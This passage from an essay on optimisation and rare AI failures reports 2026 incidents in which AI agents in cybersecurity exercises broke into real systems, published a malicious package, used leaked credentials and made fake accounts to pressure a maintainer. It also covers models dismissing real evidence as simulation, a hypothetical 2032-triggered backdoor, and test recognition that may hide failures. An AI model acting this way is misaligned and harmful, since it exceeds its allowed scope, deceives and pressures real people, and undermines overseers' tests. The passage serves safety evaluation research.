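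The routes differ in whether the exploit persists and how easy it is to see. Selection can return only answers the model already produces, and it has to find the exploit again each time. Training stores an exploit in the weights, where it is hard to see. A revised prompt is easy to read, but a short change to it can alter every later answer.

Developers often combine prompt changes, selection among many answers, and training, and the effects multiply. If a new prompt raises an exploit's probability from one in a million to one in a thousand, choosing the best of 1,000 answers finds it 63% of the time instead of 0.1%. Training on the chosen answers can then make the exploit permanent.

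### Models that acted on real systems

In these examples, a developer's procedure does the optimising. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) introduced the term mesa-optimisation for the case in which the trained model is itself an optimiser. An agent working on a long task does at least something similar. It searches for a way to complete the task by trying a plan and using the result to choose its next step.

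Several agents took harmful actions in 2026 while working on tasks that testers had set. In September, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models broke into real systems during cybersecurity exercises. In each exercise, the model had to retrieve hidden information from a simulated target. The models were told there was no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open.

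In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software repository. Fifteen outside systems, probably all run by security companies that scan new packages, installed it. One system leaked login details, which the model used to enter a company's database. In another incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name almost matched that of its fictional target. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its task impossible, tried to abort it, and broke into an outside system when the abort command failed. An internal research model also broke into outside accounts, but stopped after recognising that a target was real.

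The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately left internet access on in its own tests. UK AISI's *Incident Report* says that it ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models, and that in ten of those runs an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 was used in 43 of the runs, including nine of those ten, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

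*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this result was a one-off, using 100 simulated scenarios. Each scenario had a target the model was allowed to attack and a history of failed attempts to break into it. The study measured how often eight models tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and what reasons they gave when they didn't.

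| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery | Main reason given for stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
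| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

The zeros for GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, at the bottom, have different implications. GPT-5.5 mostly held back because it expected the attack to fail, so a more capable model with the same inclinations might go ahead. GPT-6 Astra's result is hard to interpret because, in 89% of runs, the model correctly said in its reasoning that the results of its actions were fabricated.

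### Search, or conditions that nobody had tested?

These failures were not rare under the conditions in which they happened. At a rate of nine in 43, a tester would need only about 13 runs for a 95% chance of seeing one. When Anthropic recreated the main features of the incidents in simulation, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs. The newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in 31% and 33%. An automated auditor was trying to provoke the models, so a fixed test would probably give lower rates.

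The same behaviour looked extremely rare when averaged over all tests. In its first scan, Anthropic checked about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it believed a model could have reached the internet. It found three of the incidents, which involved six runs, or about one run in 23,500. Before the incidents, Anthropic had never tested a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution, so even a very large random sample of its existing tests could have missed the problem.

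A model's failure rate can be much higher on tasks that have no permitted solution, even if the model itself hasn't changed. For example, an agent might try plans in random order and stop at the first one that works. If one working plan in 10,000 is harmful, the agent causes harm in 0.01% of tasks. But if a fault in the task blocks all the permitted plans, the agent either gives up or causes harm. The agent finds the harmful plan by searching, but a tester could expose the problem with a handful of tasks that have no permitted solution.

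The length of the runs, which lasted between 10 and 34 hours, is better evidence that search mattered. Opus 4.7 spent about 1,800 actions on its permitted target before it found the real company, so a test that stopped after 1,000 actions would have shown nothing wrong. Mythos 5 chose its harmful plan within the first 70 actions but took more than 1,300 to carry it out, trying one email provider after another until it found one that the repository accepted. A less persistent model would have failed at that stage and looked safer.

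Neither investigation measured how the rate of harmful actions grows with the number of steps, with everything else constant, so their results don't show how much of the risk came from search and how much from the condition. The clearest finding is that existing tests did not include the condition.

Short tests of the model's judgement would not have revealed this failure. When Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the outputs from the incident one at a time, they classed 79% as signs of a real system. During the incident, the model clearly did so in its reasoning for only about 1%. Reminders also lost their effect quickly. The model stopped 90% of the time when a message restating the limits of the task was the last thing it had read, but 40% of the time after three further turns of its own work.

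Järviniemi and colleagues found a similar difference between what Mythos 5 said and what it did. They edited the summary of its earlier work to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. With enough edits, the model usually said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person. But when it resumed the task, it attacked in every sample, even after 16 edits. Adding an explicit instruction not to attack reduced the attacks to 3 of 25 samples.

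A fainter version of the same behaviour had appeared in training. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's reinforcement learning episodes, the model excused reckless, dishonest or destructive actions by reasoning that its surroundings were simulated. Most of these episodes came from a group of computer tasks, some of which were unsolvable because of design flaws. Anthropic could not identify a root cause. A broader, milder kind of biased reasoning did not become more common during training, which counts against the simple explanation that the model came across this excuse and training kept rewarding it.

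### A model that waits for 2032

More thorough search and more varied conditions could both fail to expose a model that fails only when its input contains a sign of deployment, such as the year 2032 in Hilton's example. On inputs from before then, its failure probability can be exactly zero. Selecting the best of a million answers would then find no failure, because the failure requires a different input.

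A tester could try to supply that input by changing the dates on newspaper articles given to the model. But an intelligent model may detect other details that don't fit, such as the name of the president. Hilton suggests randomising the details that nobody can predict, so that a few documents might be convincing by chance. Ordinary tests would probably still miss those few, so ARC wants to estimate the probability of failure from the model's internals.

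The 2026 incidents don't fit this pattern. Hilton's model would wait for evidence that a situation was real, whereas Mythos 5 mostly found reasons to dismiss such evidence. In Anthropic's simulations, every run with a severely harmful action included a claim that the environment was fake, or at least that the people in it were. With one added line stating unambiguously that a system was on the public internet, Mythos 5 never continued with its original route for uploading the package, although in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated alternative. Anthropic also found no attempt to hide evidence and no goal beyond the assigned task.

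Low failure rates are harder to interpret in newer models, because these models recognise tests more often. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of runs across the 100 scenarios. Later Anthropic models did so much more often and also attacked less. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't tell how much of the improvement comes from better values and how much from recognising the test. If a model recognised 90% of tests and behaved well in all of those, a 30% failure rate when it didn't recognise the test would be measured as 3% overall. No one has shown that these models behave this way, but a low failure rate in tests they recognise can't rule it out.

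### When optimisation stays within tested behaviour

Optimisation doesn't always lead to failure. If a score is wrong by the same amount for every answer, it still ranks the answers correctly, and selection can only help. Moving far from the original outputs isn't harmful in itself. In Wahi's example, a shift of 0.28 nats moves probability away from the one answer that the score overrates, while a shift of 0.013 nats moves probability towards it. Training can also reduce bad behaviour. On Anthropic's test for biased reasoning, scored from 1 (best) to 10, Opus 5 improved from an average of about 4.4 early in reinforcement learning to 1.7 at the end.

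Choosing among a few answers is also very unlikely to produce a very rare failure. If one answer in a million is a failure, the best of 16 will be one at most 0.0016% of the time, however flawed the score, because the chance that any of the 16 is a failure is at most 16 in a million. A developer who has tested single answers thoroughly can therefore apply much of that evidence to a system that chooses among a few of them.

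Limiting how far optimisation can move a model's output distribution, measured in nats, gives less protection than it appears to. Choosing the best of 16 samples moves the distribution by at most 1.8 nats, but another method that moved it as far could raise the rate of the same failure to 17%. Even a limit of one nat would allow a rate of 9.5%. To keep the rate below one in a thousand using only such a limit, a developer would have to set it at about 0.006 nats, which leaves little room to improve the model.

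A KL limit does bound the average error in the score. If the score's error varies over a range of width M, moving the distribution by d nats can change the average error by at most

M × √(d/2).

At d = 0.02, this bound is a tenth of the range M. Once d reaches 2 nats, the bound guarantees nothing, because the average can't change by more than M anyway. Choosing the best of 20 answers may already push d above 2 nats.

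For rare failures, it is better to limit how many times more likely optimisation can make any answer. For example, a system could pick at random from the best-scoring 1% of its answers instead of always taking the top one. No failure would become more than 100 times as likely, so a failure with a one-in-a-million chance would have at most a one-in-10,000 chance. However, the system would often pass over its best answer, and at a billion uses a day, a one-in-10,000 chance would still mean about 100,000 failures a day.

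Long tasks weaken these limits further because small changes add up. An agent that moves 0.01 nats from its tested behaviour at each action could move 18.8 nats over the 1,881 actions in Mythos 5's transcript. That is enough to make a one-in-100-million sequence of actions certain. A limit has to cover the whole task, so longer tasks leave the agent less freedom at each step.

All such limits start from the original model. Staying close to that model offers no protection if it already causes harm in most runs of an impossible task, or if it already contains a rule about 2032. In those cases, restricting what the agent can reach may help more than restricting how hard it optimises. Anthropic believes its four incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended.
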